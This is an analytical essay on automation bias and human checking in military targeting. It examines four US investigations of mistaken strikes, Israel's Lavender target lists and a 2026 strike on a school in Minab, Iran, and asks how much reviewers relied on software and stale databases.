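CSIS says the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. Neither CSIS nor Probasco gives a figure for how often users accept a wrong detection, reject a right one or miss an object the software hasn't boxed. MORSE tested the algorithms alone, and the 84% figure for soldiers is for people working without the software. What matters in use is how well a person performs with the software, which could be better or worse than either alone.

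Analysts' reliance on the boxes wouldn't be hard to measure. A unit could plant false boxes in recorded footage whose contents are already known, the kind Cordova and colleagues wanted. Testers could also delete a few correct boxes to count omission errors, where analysts miss objects that the system hasn't marked, and include some footage without any boxes to see what analysts conclude on their own. The Army already runs regular exercises in which it could do this.

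Supporters of these systems told Manson that they could make the military more accountable, because every piece of data is tagged and investigators can trace it. These records would show who accepted what, and when, but not whether the object was really a tank. Manson told Hendrix that judging whether people vet targets properly would require the military to disclose how long they take over each decision and how many sources they check it against.

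## What do investigations of mistaken strikes say about video analysis?

Armed forces seldom disclose how long their people look at a target or what else they check, but they reveal some of this after strikes that kill the wrong people. Investigators interview those involved, review the video and radio traffic, and sometimes release a summary or transcript. Four US investigations between 2010 and 2021 examined attacks on people or buildings after aerial surveillance that lasted between an hour and two days. The published findings mention no software that labelled people or vehicles. They therefore show how crews and analysts misread what they saw without such software. Attributing a later mistake to software requires knowing how often, and in what ways, people make the same mistake without it.

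### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010 a Predator drone crew spotted three vehicles on a road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, about seven miles from US special forces and Afghan soldiers who were tracking insurgents. The vehicles carried civilians. Cloud (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, lists the Americans who followed the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was friend or foe: the drone crew in Nevada, screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the special forces unit. The unit's commander couldn't see the vehicles and had to rely on what others said about the video.

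The video showed men, vehicles, something that may have been a rifle and at least one child. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory from the investigation file, records what the screeners typed and when. At 05:34 the drone crew read out the screeners' message about a "possible weapon" on a man who had climbed into the back of a truck. The pilot and the sensor operator also thought they had seen a rifle. The pilot immediately passed the report to the gunship and to the ground force's joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who talks to aircraft on the commander's behalf. At 05:36 the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and at 05:37 they added that the child was helping the men to load it. The drone crew was less receptive to these messages than to the weapon report.

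The gunship was leaving by then, so the ground force depended on the drone crew for its picture of the convoy. The JTAC had insisted on positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the people were a lawful target, before anyone opened fire. Geographical Imaginations reports that the screeners' commander in Florida was worried enough to double the number of people on the job.

The ground commander came to believe that the vehicles held insurgents rushing to reinforce others nearby. Intercepted communications had already described insurgents massing for an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) adds that the drone crew led the commander to think the vehicles contained only armed insurgents, although people watching had spotted two children. Helicopters fired on the convoy and stopped when their crews noticed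 brightly coloured clothing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed inaccurate reporting by the drone crew and poor analysis by commanders. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010) states that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that contradicted the idea of an attacking force.

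The same screeners reported a possible weapon and a child within minutes of each other, through the same chat channel and from the same video. The crew welcomed the first report and resisted the second. The difference can't be explained by trust in the source, but it makes sense if the crew already believed it was following insurgents. Even if the rifle was real, it was weaker evidence than the crew thought, since many men in rural Afghanistan carried rifles without being insurgents.

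If a detector had marked one box "rifle" and another "child", the same crew might well have accepted the first label and dismissed the second. A researcher who averaged the two reactions would have found moderate trust in the software and missed the crew's bias.

The screeners' role was less clear-cut than their warnings suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that a civilian contractor oversaw the screeners, which surprised McHale, and that the Army captain on the ground ordered the strike partly because of the contractor's analysis. But over the radio the captain heard the drone crew's description of the convoy, which had largely dropped any mention of the children.

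### Kunduz, October 2015

Early on 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The intended target, about 400 metres away, was a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service. Afghan special forces believed that insurgents had occupied it. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, explains how the crew confused the two buildings.

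The aircraft took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack. MSF had sent in its hospital's coordinates four days before. During the flight the aircraft's satellite link failed, so the crew couldn't transmit video or exchange electronic messages. Near Kunduz the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where some of the targeting systems were less accurate.

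The JTAC gave the crew the correct coordinates for the NDS building. When the crew entered them, the aircraft's system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description the Afghans had given.

Nobody off the aircraft saw the video, so no screeners could comment on it. The JTAC had a receiver for aircraft video, but it wasn't working. *Lessons Learned Vignette*, the U.S. Department of Defense's training slides on the incident, adds that the JTAC had no line of sight to the target and that the crew didn't know this. The crew watched the hospital for more than an hour and saw several people walking around, none of whom appeared to have a weapon. At night they could see nothing that marked the building as a hospital. They asked the JTAC more than once to confirm the target.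 The JTAC, who couldn't see the building and was passing on a description of it, replied with little more than "affirmative".

The targeting system then recovered, and the coordinates lined up with the NDS building once the aircraft was back in its normal orbit. But the crew "remained fixated on the physical description", in Campbell's words, and did not rely on the coordinates. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew's weapons systems went back to the building the crew had viewed first.

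The crew began firing at 2:08 a.m. and stopped about half an hour later, after MSF had telephoned several US officials. Investigators found that at least 30 people died, and MSF later raised the number to 42. The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and blamed human errors, made worse by failures of process and equipment. Campbell also cited fatigue, because the special forces had been fighting for nearly five days and nights. Sixteen service members faced possible disciplinary or administrative action, and U.S. Central Command posted the investigation online.

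The crew received two machine outputs, first the open field and later the correct building. They were right not to fire at the field, but the wrong output still influenced them because they searched for a building near the field. Without coordinates, they would have had to search a whole city in which many buildings could have been the target, according to the training slides.

The second output was correct, but the crew rejected it. This is the clearest example of under-reliance in any of the official investigations. Their distrust is easy to understand, since the system had been plainly wrong earlier the same night. But the distance had caused that error, and once the distance changed, the crew needed to trust the system again. Some of the people Dorton interviewed about AI tools did the opposite and assumed that a tool had improved without any sign that it had.

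The crew could also have caught the mistake without trusting the system. One minute before firing, they gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to hit, which was the hospital. They already had the JTAC's coordinates for the intended target. Comparing the two would have shown that the buildings were about 400 metres apart.

Headquarters had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Campbell mentions that there was no single system for checking proposed targets against the list, though he did not consider this a cause of the strike. A program that compares coordinates is far simpler than one that recognises a tank, and an alert at Bagram would have given staff a minute to intervene. The people in Kunduz would have been safer with more reliance on simple software, although staff might have overridden the alert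 because they thought the troops on the ground were in immediate danger.

### Deir ez-Zor, September 2016

On 17 September 2016, during a US-Russian ceasefire, the US-led coalition bombed forces aligned with the Syrian government near Deir ez-Zor, thinking they were Islamic State. DW's *Errors behind US-led coalition strikes on Syrian forces* notes that the attack reportedly killed dozens of soldiers, while the US investigation could confirm 15 deaths.

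Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces* reports that two days before the strike, analysts wrongly tagged a vehicle as belonging to Islamic State. They followed it to a camp, where people treated it "with deference", and concluded that the whole camp was Islamic State's. The video also showed military weapons and vehicles, and people without recognisable uniforms, flags or insignia.

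Here the analysts themselves made the wrong identification. One intelligence analyst was sceptical before the strike, according to The Hill's *US military blames September strike against Syrian forces on human error*, but staff at the coalition's air operations centre judged the camp to be an Islamic State fighting position. In a statement quoted by DW, Central Command regretted "missed opportunities" for people on duty "to recognize and voice contrary evidence to decision-makers". The doubt may therefore never have reached anyone who could have stopped the strike.

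Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the investigation, attributed the error to "human factors". He said in a U.S. Central Command news release that the forces the coalition hit had in many ways "looked and acted like" the Islamic State forces it had been attacking for two years. Air Force Times' *Confirmation bias, mistakes led coalition to mistakenly bomb Syrian troops* (2016) reports that he also thought confirmation bias from the first misidentification had influenced other people's later decisions. His team interviewed more than 70 people, but the published summary was four heavily redacted pages, according to KRCU (2016), a public radio station.

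The inference from the vehicle to the camp contains a mistake that is easy to overlook. If soldiers greet a driver with respect, this suggests that they are on the same side, but not which side, because Syrian troops would also show deference to a Syrian officer. If the analysts were 70% sure that the vehicle belonged to Islamic State, the greeting should have made them about 70% sure that the camp did too, and no surer about the vehicle. Both conclusions still depended on the original tag, although it must have felt as if two observations supported each other.

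"Confirmation bias" covers several different things in the Deir ez-Zor case. The analysts who tagged the vehicle simply made an identification error. Those who then read the greeting as a sign of Islamic State showed confirmation bias in the strict sense. Staff who joined later may have had no belief of their own to confirm. They accepted the tag from someone else, much as an analyst might accept a label from a detector. If software had supplied the tag, this would be the case that most resembled automation bias. The investigation can't show whether the staff would have questioned a machine's tag more or less than a colleague's.

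### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a car in a family compound and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghan civilians at the airport, and US forces were receiving many warnings about further attacks.

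The US military watched Ahmadi from the air for about eight hours, and the people who ordered the strike believed that he was preparing a bomb attack. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. According to the Washington Times (2021), a child was visible on the surveillance video, but Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led the investigation, found that analysts could easily have missed the child. Nothing in the published findings suggests that a screener reported the child in time.

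The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) records that Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The Air Force classified the full report. Said found errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law of war. In Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*, he describes the strike team's conclusion as "not unreasonable", just incorrect. He thought that better communication between the people who decided on the strike and those supporting them might have raised more doubts.

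Watching Ahmadi for longer could protect him only if the analysts weighed what they saw correctly. Suppose an analyst starts out 30% sure that a man is a bomber, and then sees him do ten ordinary things, such as loading containers or stopping at an office. Each is equally likely for a bomber and for an aid worker, so the analyst should still be 30% sure at the end. But if he treats each one as slightly suspicious, say 1.2 times as likely for a bomber, he multiplies the odds by 1.2 ten times and ends up 73% sure. None of the ten misjudgements would look serious to a supervisor. The Intercept (2021) describes the Kabul errors as occurring throughout the eight hours of surveillance, which is at least compatible with small errors adding up in this way.

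It is debatable whether the child on the video counts as contrary evidence that the analysts could reasonably have noticed. Someone who reviews the footage after the strike knows there is a child to find, and will find it more easily than an analyst who was watching a car. A fairer test would be to show the last few minutes to analysts who know nothing about the case and count how many report a child. The Air Force has not published such a test.

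Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one, with its short deadline and high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his own account raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The earlier cases partly support Just Security. Analysts had two days to reconsider the vehicle near Deir ez-Zor, and the crews and screeners in Uruzgan had more than four hours, yet both groups kept to their first impression, so urgency can't be the main cause of the error. But four strikes that went wrong can't show how often the method fails, since many others may have gone right.

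### Applying the four conditions

The table checks each case against the four conditions for automation bias, in order. It counts only outputs that gave information about the target, such as a label or a position, and excludes the video itself for now.

| Case | Machine output | Output wrong? | Contrary evidence within reach? | Different judgement without it? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
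| Uruzgan | None | – | Yes, reports of children | – | Confirmation bias |
| Kunduz, distant orbit | Position in a field | Yes | Yes, the crew saw a field | Possibly, as they searched nearby | Visual misidentification |
| Kunduz, normal orbit | Position of the right building | No | – | – | Under-reliance |
| Deir ez-Zor | None reported, only analysts' tag | – | Yes, a colleague's doubt | – | Misidentification, then confirmation bias |
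| Kabul | None reported | – | Barely, a child on the video | – | Confirmation bias, poor communication |

None of the cases meets all four conditions. The distant orbit at Kunduz comes closest, but the crew recognised that the output was wrong and didn't follow it. Even so, the contrary-evidence column is similar to what automation bias would produce. In three of the four strikes, somebody had noticed a sign that the target was wrong, and in the fourth a sign was on the screen. An investigator who looked only for ignored warnings would find many here, and might blame software if any had been running. It is harder to tell whether software was to blame in more recent strikes, such as the one that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, because the US military now uses software to help choose targets.

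### Is the video itself a machine output?

One can object that the table leaves out the most important machine, the video system itself. The camera turns heat or light into shades of grey, software compresses the result, and the viewer sees a smooth picture with no indication of what has been lost. On this view, crews and commanders in all four cases trusted a machine's output as if they were seeing the scene directly.

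Low resolution can make it hard to tell a child from an adult. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres on the ground and the camera sees people from the side, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 17 pixels high and a child of 1.2 metres is 12. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the adult is about six pixels high and the child four. A drone looks down at an angle, which makes both appear shorter, so a screener may be judging age from a difference of one pixel. The screen looks equally detailed at both resolutions. A commander who hears that a drone has "eyes on" a convoy probably imagines a much clearer picture.

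But counting the feed as a machine output doesn't make these cases automation bias. In both Uruzgan and Kabul, the feed correctly showed the children, and in Uruzgan the screeners saw them. A feed also doesn't identify the people it shows. The judgment that the men were insurgents came from people, who also drew on intercepted communications and the recent fighting.

The objection is strongest for Deir ez-Zor. Coe said that the people on the ground had no flags, insignia or markings "that we could observe", and the analysts treated the lack of visible uniforms as a sign that they were Islamic State. If the uniforms were too small or too dusty to see, the analysts wrongly inferred from the picture that there were none, which is the same reasoning as in an omission error. But Coe also said that the forces weren't wearing recognisable uniforms. If so, the picture was accurate and the analysts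 drew the wrong conclusion from it. The public summary doesn't settle which happened.

The fourth condition stops being useful if the feed counts as an output, because any strike that depends on video would meet it, including the correct ones. Without the drone video, nobody would have followed the convoy in Uruzgan or Ahmadi's car, so nobody would have attacked them based on what it showed. An analyst without the footage would also have nothing to judge. The condition can be applied to a detection box because an investigator can imagine the same analyst looking at the same footage without the box, and can even run that test.

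The feed's limits belong under the third condition because they determine how much contrary evidence a person could have seen. A child who occupies four pixels is barely detectable, so an investigator should be slower to blame an analyst who missed her. Software that draws boxes has the same limits but also labels what it detects. If the picture is too coarse to distinguish children from adults, a box marked "adult male" would look more certain than anything the screeners in Florida typed, because they wrote "possible".

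The people who knew least about the video's limits were often those who never saw it. The ground commander in Uruzgan had the drone crew's description, and the JTAC in Kunduz had no video. Some of the misplaced trust in the video was therefore trust in someone's description of it.

### How often is misidentification the cause?

Civilians can die in a strike because an analyst mistook them for fighters, or because they were near the target and nobody knew they were there. Both happened in the strike on the car in Kabul. Only the first is misidentification, but better video analysis might prevent either.

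The largest official attempt to look across cases came after the New York Times reported on strikes in Syria and Afghanistan that had killed civilians, when the Pentagon gave RAND its data on civilian casualties. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, by McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, assessed how the military tries to prevent, investigate and respond to such deaths. One of the colleagues was Larry Lewis of CNA, another research organisation that works for the US military. In Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022), Michael McNerney describes misidentification and confirmation bias in the Kabul strike as part of a pattern of lessons "identified but never learned". This contradicts Said's view that the strike was unique, and McNerney had looked at far more than one incident.

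This pattern does not show how often such mistakes happen, and gaps in the records make a reliable rate hard to calculate. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that kept their data on individual spreadsheets, and quotes an officer who knew that data was missing but not how much. In one case, a new system had replaced the tool that stored the full-motion video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch the footage.

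Missing records can make a percentage unreliable. Suppose 100 strikes killed civilians, the records of 60 are good enough to establish a cause, and 24 of those 60 were misidentifications. That is 40% of the strikes with adequate records, but the share of all 100 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 40 was a misidentification, to 64%, if all of them were.

Misidentification is also the error most likely to go unrecorded. If analysts take a farmer for a fighter, the strike goes into the records as a success, and nobody has a reason to review it. The four mistakes here came to light because someone could identify the dead or the building. MSF rang the US military while the gunship was still firing, helicopter crews saw the clothing of the people they were shooting at, and journalists investigated the strike in Kabul. A farmer killed on a remote road is less likely to be identified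 this way.

The causes also depend on the kind of fighting. RAND's separate study of the battle for Raqqa, the Syrian city that Kurdish and US forces took from Islamic State in 2017, found that the main causes of civilian casualties were conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). A family sheltering in the basement of a building that fighters are using won't appear on video, however well an analyst reads it. "Lack of good intelligence" could cover both that case and a misidentified car, so the finding doesn't show what share of the casualties came from misidentification.

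RAND stressed that nothing in its Raqqa study accused coalition forces of breaking the law of war, and Said and Coe reached similar conclusions about Kabul and Deir ez-Zor. Campbell, however, concluded that some personnel at Kunduz had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, although he did not call it a war crime. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) uses the Uruzgan strike to question states' claims that following the law is enough to protect civilians. An investigator can also answer the legal question, by establishing that analysts followed the procedure and judged reasonably, without counting how often reasonable analysts who follow that procedure are wrong.

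To find out, the military could draw a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about, and give the stored video to analysts who don't know what the original team believed. Where the analysts disagreed with the original identification, investigators could look for other evidence of who the dead were. This would work only for strikes whose video can still be found and opened.

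## How much checking did machine-generated target lists receive?

In all four of those strikes, somebody had watched the target before the attack, but a person who approves an entry on a target list may see only a name or an address and a few details. Israel worked from long lists of this kind in Gaza from October 2023, and so did the United States in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In both wars, software helped compile or rank the entries.

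### From a record to a strike

A target list usually takes shape in four steps:

1. Staff keep a database of sites or people. The record for a site gives its position, what it is and when somebody last checked it.
2. Software or an analyst scores the records or ranks them, so that the likeliest or most important targets come first.
3. People review the entries and remove any that look wrong.
4. A commander approves the rest, and planners give each one a weapon and a time.

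The American process for a large campaign has more stages. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a commander first produces options for particular scenarios, which depend on a database that intelligence staff build. Defense One (2026), a defence news site, reports that planning staff then turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders telling units what to strike. US policy requires people to select every target, but Maven speeds up at least some of these stages.

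In a list of people, software may have guessed that a man is a militant, whereas in a list of sites, an analyst may have labeled a building a naval base years ago, and the software only displays that label or moves the building up the ranking. The two entries can look equally authoritative to a reviewer.

Each stage can also look like a check on the one before, but it is a check only if someone examines new evidence. Suppose a list of 1,000 sites contains 20 errors and three reviewers read it in turn. If each one compares every site with fresh imagery and independently catches 80% of the errors, about one error gets through for every six such lists. If all three read only the database records, all 20 errors get through, because each record is internally consistent.

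### Lavender

The best-known account of a machine-generated target list comes from +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, all of whom had "first-hand involvement" in using AI to generate targets, according to the news site Common Dreams. Abraham had already reported on the Gospel, a system that proposed buildings as targets. Lavender instead proposed people, scoring residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects.

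Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had marked and found that about 90% did have links to Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, in effect approving them as a whole before each name was reviewed. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked someone.

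The best-known figure for checking time is 20 seconds per target, which comes from one officer's account of their own practice. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they personally normally spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Some retellings apply the figure more broadly. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes human reviews as often a rubber stamp "as brief as 20 seconds", and *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, attributes the 20 seconds to analysts in general.

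One officer's habit can't establish what a whole army did. The six officers were anonymous, and they had agreed to talk to a magazine critical of the war. But this officer admitted their own lack of care, which people seldom invent, whereas the participants in Dorton's interviews mostly described other people's. Another officer told Abraham that they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is the clearest statement of trust in an algorithm from any serving intelligence officer discussed so far. It isn't foolish, because a grieving colleague may well be a worse judge than a classifier that is right nine times in ten.

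The Israeli military denies the central charge, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, quotes the military's statement that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. That statement and the officer's account could both be accurate, since the officer described what happened in practice rather than what was required. Opinio Juris also finds the two accounts partly compatible. It accepts that software may gather the data, much as a specialist search engine would, and asks whether anyone analysed the results before passing them to those who carry out strikes.

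### What a known error rate implies

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people with no real link to Hamas. An army that adopts the list knows in advance that it includes these people, but doesn't know who they are.

Checking only that a target is male would remove few of the wrong names. Lavender flagged people who resembled known militants, so most of its mistakes were probably men too. If 200 of the 3,700 wrong names were women, an officer who removed all 200 would leave 3,500 wrong names among 36,800, and the error rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%. Abraham reports that the system also misidentified people because they had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. An officer would need to look at the underlying intelligence to notice either problem.

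The sample doesn't justify much confidence in the 10% figure either. Sampling error is the smaller problem, since with 400 names the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. But the sample describes only the names on the list at that moment. If commanders later wanted more targets and lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone, the added names would be less certain than the ones staff had checked. Also, not everyone with a link to Hamas is a fighter.

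In the invented week of a hundred alerts, Analyst A accepted all of them and was right 90 times, the same result as approving the list without checking it. An officer who can't tell good names from bad has a reason to accept each one, because any given name is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens next. Face matches with 90% reliability would have been a great success for the police in London, where an officer stopped the person and asked for identification. In Gaza the next step was bombing, and Abraham describes Lavender as marking people's homes along with the people.

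The usual defence of brief checks is the number of targets. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence official who told Middle East Eye, a news site, that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or a working week for five people. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, or a working week for roughly 150 people. Sparing that many trained analysts in a war would be hard, and the list kept changing, but the army could have chosen to do the longer checks or to approve fewer names. The 20-second checks therefore reflect the army's priorities as much as the officer's trust in the machine.

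### How far review time counts as evidence

A short review doesn't prove over-reliance. An officer may need only 20 seconds if a colleague has already spent an hour on the file, or if the evidence is clear. In the officers' account, neither was generally true, because nobody was required to look at the raw intelligence. The 20-second figure is informative mainly because it comes with a description of what the officer did in that time.

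A long review doesn't prove that reviewers were careful either, as the discussion of Minab will show. The share of entries they reject is often a more useful measure. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 0.5% of the list, they have caught at most one in twenty of the wrong names. The Israeli military has not published a rejection rate for Lavender, though any system that records approvals could produce one.

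### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school building had once been part of their base. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that the American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time on 28 February, and that the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later.

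Counts of the dead vary. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy beside it, killing at least 157 people and wounding at least 95. In March, Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) reported more than 165 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), which covers the Pentagon's investigation, reports that 123 children were killed.

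The change to the building was visible in satellite images. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence had separated it from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a 2018 image showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also had its own website.

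Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data on the site. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes how one analyst flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. At least two other intelligence databases also had no link to the official one. The main system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on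 manual entry, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The analyst did what most guidance on automation bias asks: they looked at the evidence, doubted the record and wrote the doubt down. At Kunduz, too, a headquarters had the correct information and it made no difference. Staff in this case had seven years, while at Kunduz a matching check would have taken a minute.

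In July, three people familiar with the decisions told CNN (2026) that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and had approved strikes including the one on the school. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* (2026) adds that the warnings called for someone to vet the intelligence again.

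This fits with the story of the lost note, because the two warnings were different. The analyst's note was about this building, and commanders never saw it. The database messages reached them but warned only that the intelligence was old. Old intelligence was common, and The Decoder mentions target data in Syria in the mid-2010s that was 10 or 20 years old. If most entries on a list carry the same warning, it can't show a commander which ones have become schools, and people soon learn to click past it. Commanders could still have taken the messages as a sign that the whole list needed another look before the war started.

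### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon has published very little. In March, officials disclosed the preliminary findings that the United States was responsible. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the investigation was then delayed because failures going back years needed further examination, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end".

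On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of a probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Eleven days later, Senator Tim Kaine asked in a letter how analysts can report concerns about a target, what happens after they do, and why the school had stayed on the list (Kaine, 2026). He wrote that the military had continued to revalidate the building as a legitimate target. The report was still unpublished on 23 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The account below therefore relies on officials who spoke to journalists, and sometimes on one outlet's summary of another's reporting.

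### Human analysts or speed?

In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) blamed the people who had built the target lists. Former military officials told Albergotti that the US military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The compound in Minab would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance, and had probably been on a list that Central Command had kept for decades. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would ask for software to compare old and new images of the site. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had requested this for Minab.

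Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information, including web search results that would have shown the school. That depends on what the AI can access, since a program limited to the official database would make the same mistake as a person limited to it, and would make it faster. Much of the account also describes what usually happens, in phrases such as "would have", which is weaker evidence than a record of what reviewers did that week.

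Others blame the pace of the campaign. Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving targets through the process faster than people can validate them. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the count had reached 13,000 after a month. The former officials it cites thought that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

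Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation in September combines the two explanations. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than this. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one, though Central Command has disputed that figure, according to the Associated Press. No civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

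Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no flag for Minab. That expectation is the most relevant detail for automation bias. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, staff were relying on a check that nobody had built. The watchstander off Virginia made a similar mistake about a setting, but could see a label on the screen and ask what it meant, which is much harder to do with an alert that doesn't appear.

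Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Maven may only have ranked an entry that was already in the database, so the report does not prove that an algorithm chose the school. Early reports blamed a chatbot, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* finds that the chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role.

Speed can't explain the original error, because the record was out of date years before the war and staff who were in no hurry had revalidated it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places Minab alongside Kunduz and Kabul, and is right that the military made such mistakes before it had Maven.

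Speed might explain why nobody caught the error at the end, but a check need not have delayed the war by long. If checking a site against recent images and a web search takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about two eight-hour days for 31 people. A large headquarters could manage that. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill such jobs, so the military may not have had 31 people who knew how to do the checks.

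The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional formal check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

### Lavender and Minab against the four conditions

Minab needs several rows here, because the staff received more than one thing from their systems.

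| What staff had in front of them | Did it reach them? | Was it wrong? | Contrary evidence within reach? | Different judgement without it? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender's names | Yes | About one in ten | Yes, in the raw intelligence | Probably | Over-reliance that the army permitted |
| Minab: the old record | Yes | Yes | Yes, images and a website | Almost certainly | Trust in a stale database |
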